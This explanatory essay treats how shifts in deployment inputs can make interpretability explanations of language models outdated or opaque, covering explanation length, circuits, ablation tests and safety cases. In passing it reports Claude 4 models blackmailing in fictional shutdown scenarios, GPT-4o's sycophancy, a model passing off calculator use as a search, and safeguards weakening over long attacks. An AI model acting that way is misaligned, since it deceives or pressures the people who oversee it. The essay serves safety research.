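# How a change in inputs after deployment can make a model's behavior opaque

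## What does it mean to explain a model's behavior on a set of inputs?

A neural network uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to turn inputs into outputs. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. Researchers therefore look for explanations, which are simpler objects that account for what the network does, such as a rule, a handful of the network's components or a much smaller model. They find and check each explanation on a particular set of inputs. A network may follow a short, understandable rule on those inputs but have no short description on others, and after release users determine most of the inputs it receives. This matters for safety because some researchers want to use explanations as evidence that an AI system is safe enough to deploy.

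### Inputs and how often they occur

Once training ends, the weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed function. A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software around it picks one fragment, appends it to the text and runs the function again. In a chat, the input is the whole conversation so far, plus any instructions the developer has placed in front of it. When the model works as an agent that can run code, call other programs or send messages, the input also contains the results of those actions. After an hour of such work, most of the input may come from the model and its tools, and very little from the user.

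An input distribution is how often each kind of input occurs, in testing or in deployment. Any failure rate that a developer reports depends on the input distribution. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, includes this dependence in its notation. The researchers sample past conversations with an older model $Y$, cut each one off after a user's message, and have a new model $X$ write the next reply. They write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the share of these replies that show misbehavior of type $c$. The notation includes both $X$ and $Y$ because the rate can change when either the model writing the replies or the conversations change.

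The standard machine learning term for a change of the second sort is distribution shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as a difference between the training and test distributions, $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. For an explanation, the relevant difference is between the inputs researchers tested it on and the inputs the network receives in deployment, with the weights unchanged.

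### Short chats and long sessions

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, nearly doubled in length. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median hovered around 45 seconds, so a test set of typical turns would have shown almost none of the increase. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release. Anthropic therefore suspects that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. After mid-January, the longest turns got somewhat shorter as the user base doubled.

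A model can behave quite differently as an agent than it does in chat. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, its leading ones in 2025, sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where an agent faced shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in training. The data meant to make the models harmless was overwhelmingly ordinary chat without tool use, which had been enough when people mostly chatted with models but was not enough for agents. This is the researchers' judgment among three candidate explanations, but one experiment fits it well. When they added descriptions of tools to the chat tasks used in training, misbehavior in the agent scenarios fell substantially, even though the tasks didn't require the tools. A developer who tested the models only on chats would have seen no sign of the problem.

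The length of a conversation can also affect a model's behavior. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. A user who mentions suicide early on gets a hotline number, but many messages later the same user may get an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three models with downloadable weights mostly replied safely on the first turn of a deliberate attack, but the share of safe replies fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. The study covered only two harmful objectives, so the exact figure should not carry much weight.

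Agents can also become safer as a session gets longer. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed 400 safety threats at eight depths in agents' sessions and found that agents handled threats substantially better after five to ten routine tasks than at the start. Existing benchmarks open with the threat, so they would make these agents look less safe than they are in the middle of a session.

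Williams and colleagues measured how much ordinary changes in traffic alter ChatGPT's behavior. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its predecessor's traffic and from its own, and compared the two sets of answers to isolate the effect of the inputs. They then compared its answers on its own traffic with what it had done in real use, to isolate the effect of an unrealistic test environment. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

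That is fairly reassuring about moving from one chat model to the next. But the comparison left out agentic coding and business traffic, and the method cannot detect behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also warns that past traffic may be a poor guide after a major product change or the release of a new tool.

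In all of these cases, the same weights can receive different inputs. Retraining instead changes the weights and produces a new function. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, for instance by validating users' doubts and fueling their anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An explanation of the old GPT-4o might have failed for the new one even on identical conversations. The developer at least knows the date of such an update, whereas inputs can change without a release or a new model name or version number.

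### Circuits, feature dictionaries and probes

Mechanistic interpretability looks for explanations inside networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a high standard for understanding a network. One must be able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Most work in the field examines activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output.

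A circuit is a subset of the network's components that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out a particular behavior. To find one, researchers choose a task and a dataset of examples. They then replace the activations of individual components with those from a different input, and keep the components where this changes the model's answer. The dataset is therefore part of the circuit's definition.

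A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions in a network's activations, each meant to stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network that learns such a list by rebuilding the original network's activations from only a few entries at a time. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect some property, such as deception, from a network's activations. It needs examples that someone has already labeled. It also picks up correlations, so the activations it relies on may play no part in producing the network's answer.

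### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches a network's outputs or the internal computation that produces them. For example, suppose a network returns the absolute value of a number, and researchers have only given it positive numbers. The explanation "it returns its input" matches the network's output for every number they have tried, but it is wrong for every negative number.

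More generally, let $f$ be the network, $E$ the explanation and $P$ the input distribution. The rate of disagreement is

$$d_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}\,[E(x) \neq f(x)],$$

and the explanation is good enough on $P$ if this rate stays within some tolerance that its users accept. Suppose an explanation disagrees with the network on 1% of short chats and 30% of long agent sessions. If long sessions make up 2% of the inputs, the overall rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.6%, which passes with a tolerance of 2%. If they grow to 40% of the inputs, the rate becomes 12.6%. Neither the network nor the explanation has changed. The length of the shortest explanation that stays within the tolerance depends on the input distribution as well.

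Sharkey and colleagues infer that a circuit can approximate a network well on average over a dataset but badly on any individual example. They cite work by Miller and colleagues in which the network's performance varied widely between examples of a single task.

Agreement in the internal computation is harder to establish. Two sorting algorithms can return the same sorted list by entirely different steps, and Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows that a transcoder can likewise match a network's outputs in the wrong way. His network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, computed as

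$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Trained on random lists, the transcoder recovered these two parts for each position. Olah then made 5% of the training data one particular list, with ones in the first three places and zeros everywhere else. The transcoder now acquired a feature for that list alone, although the network treats the list like any other. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features at once, and one dedicated feature is cheaper than three general ones.

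Olah worries that a substitute mechanism of this kind may behave differently from the network on unfamiliar inputs, even when the two agree closely on familiar ones. He presents the result as preliminary, and in the toy model he could largely remove the fault by adding a training penalty that pushed the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the network does. Still, the network in this example is about as simple as networks get, and someone checking only outputs could easily have missed the difference.

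### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Nuclear power and aviation have used them for years. They spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had cast doubt on the older practice of checking a design against fixed rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, adapt the idea to the most capable AI systems and divide a safety case into four parts:

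- The objective is the requirement that the system has to meet. In the sketch that the paper offers, the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million.
- The argument explains why the evidence is reason enough to think the objective met. The sketch argues that the system lacks the capabilities to cause such harm even if it tried.
- The evidence consists of the facts behind the argument, such as test results, expert judgments and reports from outside teams that have attacked the system.
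- The scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds. It covers the system and its safeguards, who has access, how long the case remains valid, and which changes call for a new one.

Without knowing how a network works internally, developers can argue that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Buhl and colleagues expect this argument to fail as systems become capable enough to be dangerous. Developers will then have to argue that safeguards contain the system, or that it reliably does no harm even though it could. Behavioral tests are weaker evidence for these claims, because a system may act differently to pass them. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest that safety cases may increasingly need a mechanistic understanding of the system, which they grant even developers did not have in 2024.

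Suppose a developer gets that far. Researchers have found a circuit that accounts for how a model reports on its own actions, along with a probe that fires when a report is false. They have checked both on thousands of short chats, and the safety case depends on them. Then customers start to give the model day-long tasks. The findings still hold for short chats, but they may no longer support the safety case's objective. The scope of the case should make this clear, ideally by defining an operating domain that states the inputs for which the case holds. However, in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, both examples of conditions requiring a new case involve gains in capability, through better prompting and supporting software or through further training. A change in what users ask for would not meet either condition if the model's capabilities stayed the same.

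Perfect accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't show how a model will behave on new ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks on simple artificial tasks in which several rules all give perfect accuracy on familiar inputs but different answers on new ones. The networks varied in which rule they followed on new inputs. The researchers could predict the rule from the networks' attention patterns on familiar inputs alone. These patterns record how strongly each part of an input draws on the others. But when the researchers disabled the parts of the networks that produced the patterns, they found that some patterns worked against the rule they had been used to predict. So, at least in tasks this simple, a network's internals can help researchers predict its behavior on untested inputs, even when they are a poor guide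 to what causes that behavior. A safety case for a deployed model needs stronger support than this. If it relies on an explanation that researchers checked on one set of inputs, it may no longer hold when the inputs change.

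## Can a change in inputs turn easily described behavior into behavior with no short description?

A change in inputs can, at least in principle, turn easily described behavior into behavior with no short description. When an explanation fails on new inputs, another short explanation may fit them, or none may exist. To tell these cases apart, we need a measure of how long an explanation must be on a given input distribution. Algorithmic information theory provides one by defining an object's complexity as the length of its shortest description.

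### Explanation length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A function that returns 1 for every input has very low complexity. A table of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because for nearly all such tables no program is much shorter than a list of the entries. The choice of programming language matters little when programs are long, because it changes the complexity by at most the fixed length of a program that translates between the languages.

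Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines explanation length for a model $f$, a tolerance $\delta$ and an input distribution $D$. If an output either matches the model's or doesn't, his definition becomes

$$\kappa_f^D(\delta) = \min\,\{K(E) : \Pr_{x \sim D}[E(x) \neq f(x)] \le \delta\},$$

where $K(E)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the explanation $E$. In words, it is the length of the shortest program whose expected disagreement with the model, on inputs drawn from $D$, is at most $\delta$. A looser tolerance can only shorten it. It also never exceeds $K(f)$, since the model is a perfect explanation of itself, though that is little comfort when the model has billions of weights.

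Rao also considers worst-case error, which is the largest disagreement on any possible input. With yes-or-no outputs, one wrong answer makes the worst-case error 1. An explanation with a low worst-case error has a low expected error on every distribution, but a low expected error on one distribution doesn't guarantee a low worst-case error. A developer who reports 99% agreement on test inputs has measured expected error.

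Rao derives an upper bound on how long an explanation needs to be for models whose inputs are lists of $d$ numbers and whose output changes only gradually as the inputs change. One way to explain such a model is to cover the inputs with small boxes and write down one output for each box. If the inputs that actually occur vary in only $d_B$ independent ways, the number of boxes grows like $(1/\delta)^{d_B}$, where $\delta$ is now the permitted numerical error. With an error of 0.1, that is on the order of a hundred boxes for inputs that vary in two ways and ten billion for inputs that vary in ten. A shift that makes the inputs more varied can therefore make this kind of explanation impractically long. Because the bound is only an upper one, some models have much shorter descriptions. For example, a model that just adds up its inputs can be described in one line on any distribution.

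A local explanation only has to work near a particular input. Rao proves that, at a given length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate in the worst case as the best global one, since it has fewer inputs to get right. He also claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with $\log(Lr/\delta)$, where $r$ is the radius of the neighborhood and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change. His proof works when $r \le \delta/L$, because the output then changes by at most $\delta$ within the neighborhood and a single constant can approximate it. For larger neighborhoods, he divides the space into small balls and describes a program that finds the right ball and returns its constant. The program has to store these constants, but Rao doesn't count them in its length. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius to $2\delta/L$ requires at least $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ balls.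 So the proof guarantees a short local explanation only where the model's output barely changes.

### Zero error on the tested inputs

According to one of Rao's lemmas, any explanation simpler than the model has nonzero error. For worst-case error, this is true almost by definition. A program that matches the model on every input computes the model, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program that computes it.

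The lemma can fail for expected error when $D$ never produces some inputs. For example, a model might follow a short rule on every input that $D$ produces and return entries from a random table on all others. The rule is far simpler than the model, yet the rule's expected error is zero.

Rao's proof addresses distributions of this kind, but it fails for them. He replaces the model with a second function that matches it on the inputs in $D$ and does something simple elsewhere, and he argues that this function is simpler than the model. He then claims that adding corrections for the remaining inputs would give a description of the model shorter than the shortest one possible, which is a contradiction. But in the example the corrections are the random table, which accounts for nearly all of the model's complexity, so there is no contradiction. Rao's theorem that a perfect explanation must be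 exactly as complex as the model depends on this lemma, so it has the same gap.

Because of this gap, a shift in inputs can make a model's behavior opaque. The lemma is false, so a short explanation with zero error on $D$ puts no limit on what the model does on other inputs. If the lemma were true, a developer with such an explanation could conclude that the whole model was simple, including on new inputs. Requiring $D$ to include every input would not help much. If the random table applied to one input in a billion, the rule's error would be nonzero, as the lemma requires, but no realistic test would detect it.

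Random sampling can miss exceptions even when they matter a good deal to how the network is built. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) studies how to test whether a network follows the short rule of always returning 0. For some networks that break this rule, a tester who draws inputs uniformly at random needs exponentially many, in the number of input bits, to find an exception. A tester who samples the weights instead can reject the same networks in constant time.

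Rao also argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. Because his proof bounds the worst-case error, it rules out a short explanation that is right on every input, but not one that is right on 99% of the inputs from a stated distribution. His recommendations allow for this, since he suggests that regulators set requirements for particular purposes, each with its own set of inputs and error tolerance.

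### A rule and a random table

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and its inputs fall into two regions. In region A it follows a rule that takes 100 bits to write down. Region B contains $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ equally likely inputs. The model always gives the same answer to each of them, but the answers have no pattern, as if someone had flipped a coin for each input before training. The rule from region A correctly predicts half of the answers in B. Let the tolerance $\delta$ be 1%, and let $p$ be the share of inputs that fall in B.

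Someone who uses the rule everywhere is wrong on a share $p/2$ of all inputs. Up to $p = 2\%$ this is within the tolerance, so 100 bits are enough. Above 2%, the explanation has to do better than chance in region B. It makes no mistakes in A, so it can use up the whole tolerance in B, where it may be wrong on a share $\delta/p$ of the inputs. The additional length is about

$$N\,(1 - H(\delta/p)), \qquad H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

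$H$ is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 at $q = 0$ to 1 at $q = 1/2$.

This formula follows from Vereshchagin and Vitányi's results in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* on how short a description of a string of bits can be if it may get some of the bits wrong. The lower limit comes from counting. Region B has $2^N$ possible tables, and a description that may be wrong on a share $q$ of the entries is accurate enough for at most $2^{NH(q)}$ of them. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ programs of at most $k$ bits, so $k$ must be at least about $N(1 - H(q))$ for these programs to describe most tables accurately enough. Vereshchagin and Vitányi also show that every table has a description of about this length, up to a term that grows with the logarithm of $N$.

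| Share of inputs in B | Highest error rate within B | Additional bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 0 |
| 2.1% | 47.6% | 1,600 |
| 3% | 33.3% | 82,000 |
| 4% | 25% | 189,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 531,000 |
| 100% | 1% | 919,000 |

The model is the same in every row. When B's share rises from 2% to 2.1%, the shortest explanation becomes about 17 times as long. By 10%, it has grown from 100 bits to more than half a million.

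For the 4% figure, three quarters of the answers in B have to be right, which takes fewer bits than it may seem. Listing half the table and guessing the rest takes 500,000 bits. Sorting the answers into groups of three and recording only the majority answer in each group takes one bit per group, or about 333,000 bits, and also gets three quarters right on average. Better codes over longer groups can approach 189,000 bits, but for nearly all tables they can't go much below that.

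Rao's theorem about the same situation is far too pessimistic. He states that for a random yes-or-no function, any explanation with up to almost one bit per input is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But listing the outputs for three quarters of the inputs and guessing the rest takes 0.75 bits per input and is wrong on only about an eighth. The calculation in his proof supports a limit of about 0.18 bits per input, close to the 0.189 in the example.

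The example assumes that the inputs in B are equally likely. If a thousand of them made up nearly all of B's traffic, the explanation could list those thousand answers and guess the others. The example also assumes that it is easy to tell which region an input belongs to, since the explanation would otherwise need additional bits for that, and that the rule makes no errors in A, which would use up some of the tolerance. Finally, it assumes that B is large. With only a thousand inputs in B, the additional length at 4% would be about 190 bits, too few to make the behavior opaque. A stricter tolerance lowers the threshold, so at 0.1% the rule would fail once B made up more than 0.2% of inputs.

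The assumption of randomness matters most. A large network has room for such a table, since a billion 16-bit weights hold 16 billion bits. Whether real networks behave like this on unfamiliar inputs has to be tested separately.

Behavior can also lie between a rule and a random table, and then explanation length may rise unevenly. Vereshchagin and Vitányi construct a string for which raising the permitted error rate from one sixth to one third shortens the description by almost nothing. If region B held a table of this kind, the additional length would reach about 82,000 bits at $p = 3\%$, stay there until 6%, and then rise to about 263,000 at 10%. A developer who saw no change between 3% and 6% might well conclude that the explanation would not get any longer.

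### Outdated, opaque or simpler

The old rule can also fail while the model's behavior remains easy to describe. Suppose that in region B the model always gives the opposite of the answer the rule predicts, instead of following a random table. The rule is then wrong on every input in B, so its error rate exceeds the 1% tolerance once more than 1% of inputs fall in B. But the rule can be corrected by adding "reverse the answer in region B", which takes a few bits plus however many are needed to recognize the region. Similarly, "it removes the minus sign" describes the absolute-value network on all numbers and is about as short as "it returns its input".

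If B holds the random table, the old rule is right half the time there and stays within the tolerance until B's share reaches 2%. The old rule makes fewer errors than in the reversed case, but no short correction exists. B is then an opaque region, a set of inputs on which no short explanation stays within the tolerance. The old explanation's error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a short explanation exists, and a developer has to look for a new one on the new inputs.

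Finding a short explanation that works proves that the region isn't opaque, but failing to find one proves little, because no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Vereshchagin and Vitányi note that it can be approximated from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs, but not from below. For a real network, "opaque" will usually mean that capable people and tools have looked for a short explanation and haven't found one.

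Behavior can also become simpler on new inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives the example of a small ReLU network that learns $x^2$ from points between −3 and 3. The network computes a function made of straight pieces, and beyond the last breakpoint it continues the final piece forever. It needs many short pieces to follow the curve inside the interval, but on either side of it, a single straight line describes everything the network does. A line that leaves the interval at height 9 with slope 6, the curve's slope there, reaches 51 at $x = 10$, where the correct answer is 100. Networks with bounded units instead approach a constant far from their training data.

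So the network's behavior is easier to describe where its answers are worse. For a safety case, this may still be better than opaque behavior, since the developer can at least predict the errors. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, whose inputs are texts and can't grow without limit the way numbers can, but a chatbot that gave the same refusal to every unfamiliar request would be comparable.

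For some functions, no shift can create an opaque region at all. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, measure an explanation by the depth of a decision tree, which is the largest number of yes-or-no questions it asks before it gives an answer. The questions come from a fixed set, such as "Is this number above 5?" They prove that if this set is simple enough, every yes-or-no function falls into one of three classes:

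- On some input distributions, no tree comes arbitrarily close to the function.
- On every distribution some tree comes as close as one likes, but no limit on depth, even one that depends on the accuracy, works for all distributions.
- A single limit on depth works for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

For a function with a single limit on tree depth, a shift in inputs can make one tree outdated, but another tree within the limit will always fit the new inputs. There is no intermediate case, such as a function whose trees must get slowly but predictably deeper as accuracy improves.

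Bressan and colleagues illustrate this with a ball, which in two dimensions is a disk. The function says whether a point lies inside the disk, and each question in the tree asks which side of a straight line the point is on. If the points are spread widely, a polygon with a few sides approximates the disk well. The polygon has to follow the disk's edge more closely if the points crowd around it. A regular polygon drawn inside the circle needs about 22 sides to stay within 1% of the radius and about 222 to stay within 0.01%. The researchers expect the tree to keep growing as the points move closer to the edge. But if there is a gap just outside the disk where no points fall, one polygon whose edge lies in the gap works for every distribution.

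A short program can describe a disk exactly on any distribution by squaring the two coordinates, adding them and comparing the sum with 1. The disk therefore never becomes opaque if we measure descriptions by program length, although it can if we count straight cuts. Whether a region is opaque depends on the kind of explanation we accept.

### Completely faithful explanations

In all of these examples, the explanation is allowed some errors. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, ask what happens if it isn't, and they do so for models that choose their outputs partly at random, as language models do. Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives output $y$ to input $x$. A completely faithful explanation $e_x$ is a text from which one can compute all of these probabilities for $x$ as precisely as one likes. Let $\ell$ be its length in bits. For every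 input and output,

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c,$$

where $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output.

When $y$ is the correct answer, the first term measures performance. It is zero if the model is certain of the answer and grows as the model's probability for it falls. The inequality holds because anyone who has the explanation can reconstruct the model's probabilities and then needs only about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ more bits to single out $y$. The explanation and those bits together describe $y$, so they can't be much shorter than its shortest description. Suppose the correct answer takes 1,000 bits to produce from the question and the model gives it a probability of $2^{-200}$. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation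 of the model's behavior on that question needs about 780 bits.

The same inequality holds for averages over any distribution of questions and correct answers, so it still applies when that distribution shifts. If users move on to tasks whose answers take more bits to produce, either the model performs worse or completely faithful explanations of it get longer. Suzuki and Wang express this as four conditions that can't all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can understand, and complete faithfulness.

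The inequality doesn't always require a long explanation. If the correct answers are as unpredictable as coin flips, even the best model gives each a low probability, and the performance term alone can satisfy the inequality. The explanation has to be long when the answers are complex and the model still predicts them well. Suzuki and Wang construct an extreme case in which the correct output is always the same complicated string. A model that gives this string probability 1 has to contain it in some form, and so does any completely faithful explanation.

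The larger limit is that the result applies only to completely faithful explanations. In the example of the rule and the random table, an explanation that is right on every possible input takes about a million bits whatever the value of $p$. With a tolerance of 1%, the length rises from 100 bits to about 919,000 as $p$ increases. The inequality doesn't determine where in that range an explanation falls, so it can't be used to tell whether a shift has made a region opaque. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work. They advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use. Which parts matter depends on the inputs the model will receive.

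### Program length and human understanding

Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be understood. To show that it is necessary, they compare the size of a model with how much a person can read. Someone reading day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with 7 billion weights, small by 2026 standards, has 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per weight. Its weights are a completely faithful explanation of its behavior, but nobody could read them all in a year.

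An explanation can be well within those limits and still not help anyone understand the model. The 531,000 bits in the example's 10% row would take a little over an hour to read. Suzuki and Wang also cite the record for memorizing digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. That is more than the 189,000 bits needed at 4%. But a person who had memorized the table for region B could only look up the model's answers and would not know why it gave them.

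Very short programs can be just as unhelpful. A few lines of code can produce the digits of pi, but someone shown a stretch from the middle would be unlikely to find the pattern. If the answers in region B came from a good cipher with a 128-bit key, their explanation length would be small, but in practice nobody without the key could tell them from coin flips. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, a limitation that Suzuki and Wang acknowledge for their own result, so a short program could take a century to predict the model's next action and be of no use to a developer.

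Program length can also overstate how long an explanation a person needs. "It answers in French when the question is in French" is short for a person, but a program that recognizes French is fairly long, because Kolmogorov complexity counts the bits needed to define a concept people already have. For the same reason, and because the choice of programming language can change the shortest program's length by up to the length of a translator, a difference of a few hundred bits between two explanations means very little. The jump from 100 bits to 531,000 is too large to be explained by the choice of programming language.

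## Do simplified models and circuits still match the network on new inputs?

Simplified models and circuits often match a network less closely on new inputs than on the inputs researchers used to find them. In most cases studied so far, the explanation was outdated, because the network's answers still followed a short rule or a slightly different circuit reproduced them. None of the studies below establishes an opaque region, but most used small networks and tasks that a short rule can solve, so opaque behavior was unlikely from the start.

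### Simplified models of small transformers

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. The network had to predict closing brackets, which takes only one rule, to close the most recent bracket that is still open.

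A transformer finds that bracket with attention. At each position it computes a list of numbers, the query, and compares it with another list, the key, for every earlier position. The better the match, the more the network draws on that position. The researchers simplified this step in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The researchers applied it to queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and kept only the first few of 32 directions.
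- Clustering sorts the same queries and keys into groups and replaces each one with the center of its group.
- One-hot attention makes the network draw only on the best-matching position. It needs no data.

On new strings with familiar bracket patterns, a simplified version of the model with four directions made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the two agreed considerably less often, although the original remained almost perfect. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded.

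One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original network on every test except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate, so anyone who relied on it would have expected the network to make fewer mistakes than it does.

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks to predict the next character of Java programs and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement between the simplified and original networks was consistently lower in the new languages than in Java. The largest drop came when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. Among predictions that the original got right, simplifying a single attention head (a unit that computes attention) reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Agreement did not visibly drop on more deeply nested Java or, in a separate task, on commands that combined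 other words with a verb the network had seen only on its own in training.

On unfamiliar bracket patterns, the simplified model no longer matched the original. The original still chose the correct closing bracket almost every time, so the one-line rule described its answers. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to the new inputs as well might eliminate some of the gaps. They also warn that the method can drop a feature that matters for new inputs because it accounts for so little of the variation.

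The deeper strings are harder to explain because the network gets about a quarter of the predictions wrong, and a good explanation has to predict these errors too. Some errors follow a pattern in which the network attends to a bracket two levels too high or too low. The experiments don't show how long a description of all the errors would have to be.

### How an ablation test works

To test a circuit, researchers ablate, or switch off, everything outside it and check whether the network still gives the same answers. The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. The circuit fills in the recipient's name in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". According to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the circuit, it finds the names, discards any that occurs twice and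 outputs the remaining one.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, review the many ways to run such a test. A common version has four steps:

1. Run the network on a test prompt and record its answer.
2. Run it on a reference prompt, such as the same sentence with three different names, and store what each component outputs.
3. Run the test prompt again, but replace the output of every component outside the circuit with the stored value.
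4. Compare the new answer with the first one.

Let $M(x)$ be the network's output on a test prompt $x$, and let $C(x, \tilde{x})$ be the circuit's output when the replacement values come from a reference prompt $\tilde{x}$. The average disagreement is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; \tilde{x} \sim \tilde{D}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde{x})\big)\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the circuit gives each word the same probability as the network does. If the network gives one word a probability of 1, the divergence is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the circuit's probability for that word.

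The input distribution enters this formula as both the test prompts $D$ and the reference prompts $\tilde{D}$. As Miller and colleagues explain, the replacement deletes only information that varies across the reference prompts. If every prompt describes one person giving something to another, the components that recognize this kind of sentence keep supplying the right information, even though they are outside the circuit. A high score therefore means the circuit accounts for the choice of name in such sentences. On other text, those components may supply different information.

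Researchers can also replace activations with zeros or with averages over many prompts. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The choice can change the conclusion about a circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested circuits from several families of models, and all scored at least 0.91 out of 1 when the replacement values came from other prompts, but scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 when the replacement values were zeros.

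### Worst-case prompts

A circuit can match the network well on average and still fail completely on some prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts for three published circuits. One was the name circuit, another completes a range of years with a later year, and the third predicts the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. They tried a million pairs of test and reference prompts for each circuit. In one experiment they paired the prompts as the circuits' discoverers had, for instance with the same place and object in both sentences. In the other they paired the prompts freely.

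| Circuit | Mean divergence, matched | Worst, matched | Mean divergence, mixed | Worst, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Years | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

If the network is certain of a name, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that name a probability of about 55%. At a divergence of 5.15, the probability is about 0.6%. The test prompts came from the same task in both experiments, so the choice of reference prompts caused most of the difference.

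The mixed figures for the name circuit need some caution, though. In two of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top answer is the same name as the network's. GPT-2 assigns probabilities to about 50,000 possible fragments of text, so its top answer always has a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, which corresponds to a divergence of about 11. The values listed for these two pairs are above 13, so either those values or the listed answers are almost certainly wrong.

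Even on matched pairs, the name circuit can disagree with the network. When Jacob gives a necklace in a sentence about Stephen and Jacob, the network predicts "Stephen" but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. The circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, and because the dataset contained only eight objects, it might do just as badly on others. If such sentences became more common, the circuit's average score would fall even though they all belong to the original task. The circuit for years did much better, and its top predictions were valid even in its ten worst matched cases.

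When the name circuit fails in these cases, the full network still gives the correct name, so a short rule still describes the network's answers. However, the circuit does not fully explain how the network arrives at them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They think researchers could probably repair the failures that follow a clear pattern. Other failures looked random to them, and they did not search for a larger circuit, so it is still an open question whether the internal computation has a short description.

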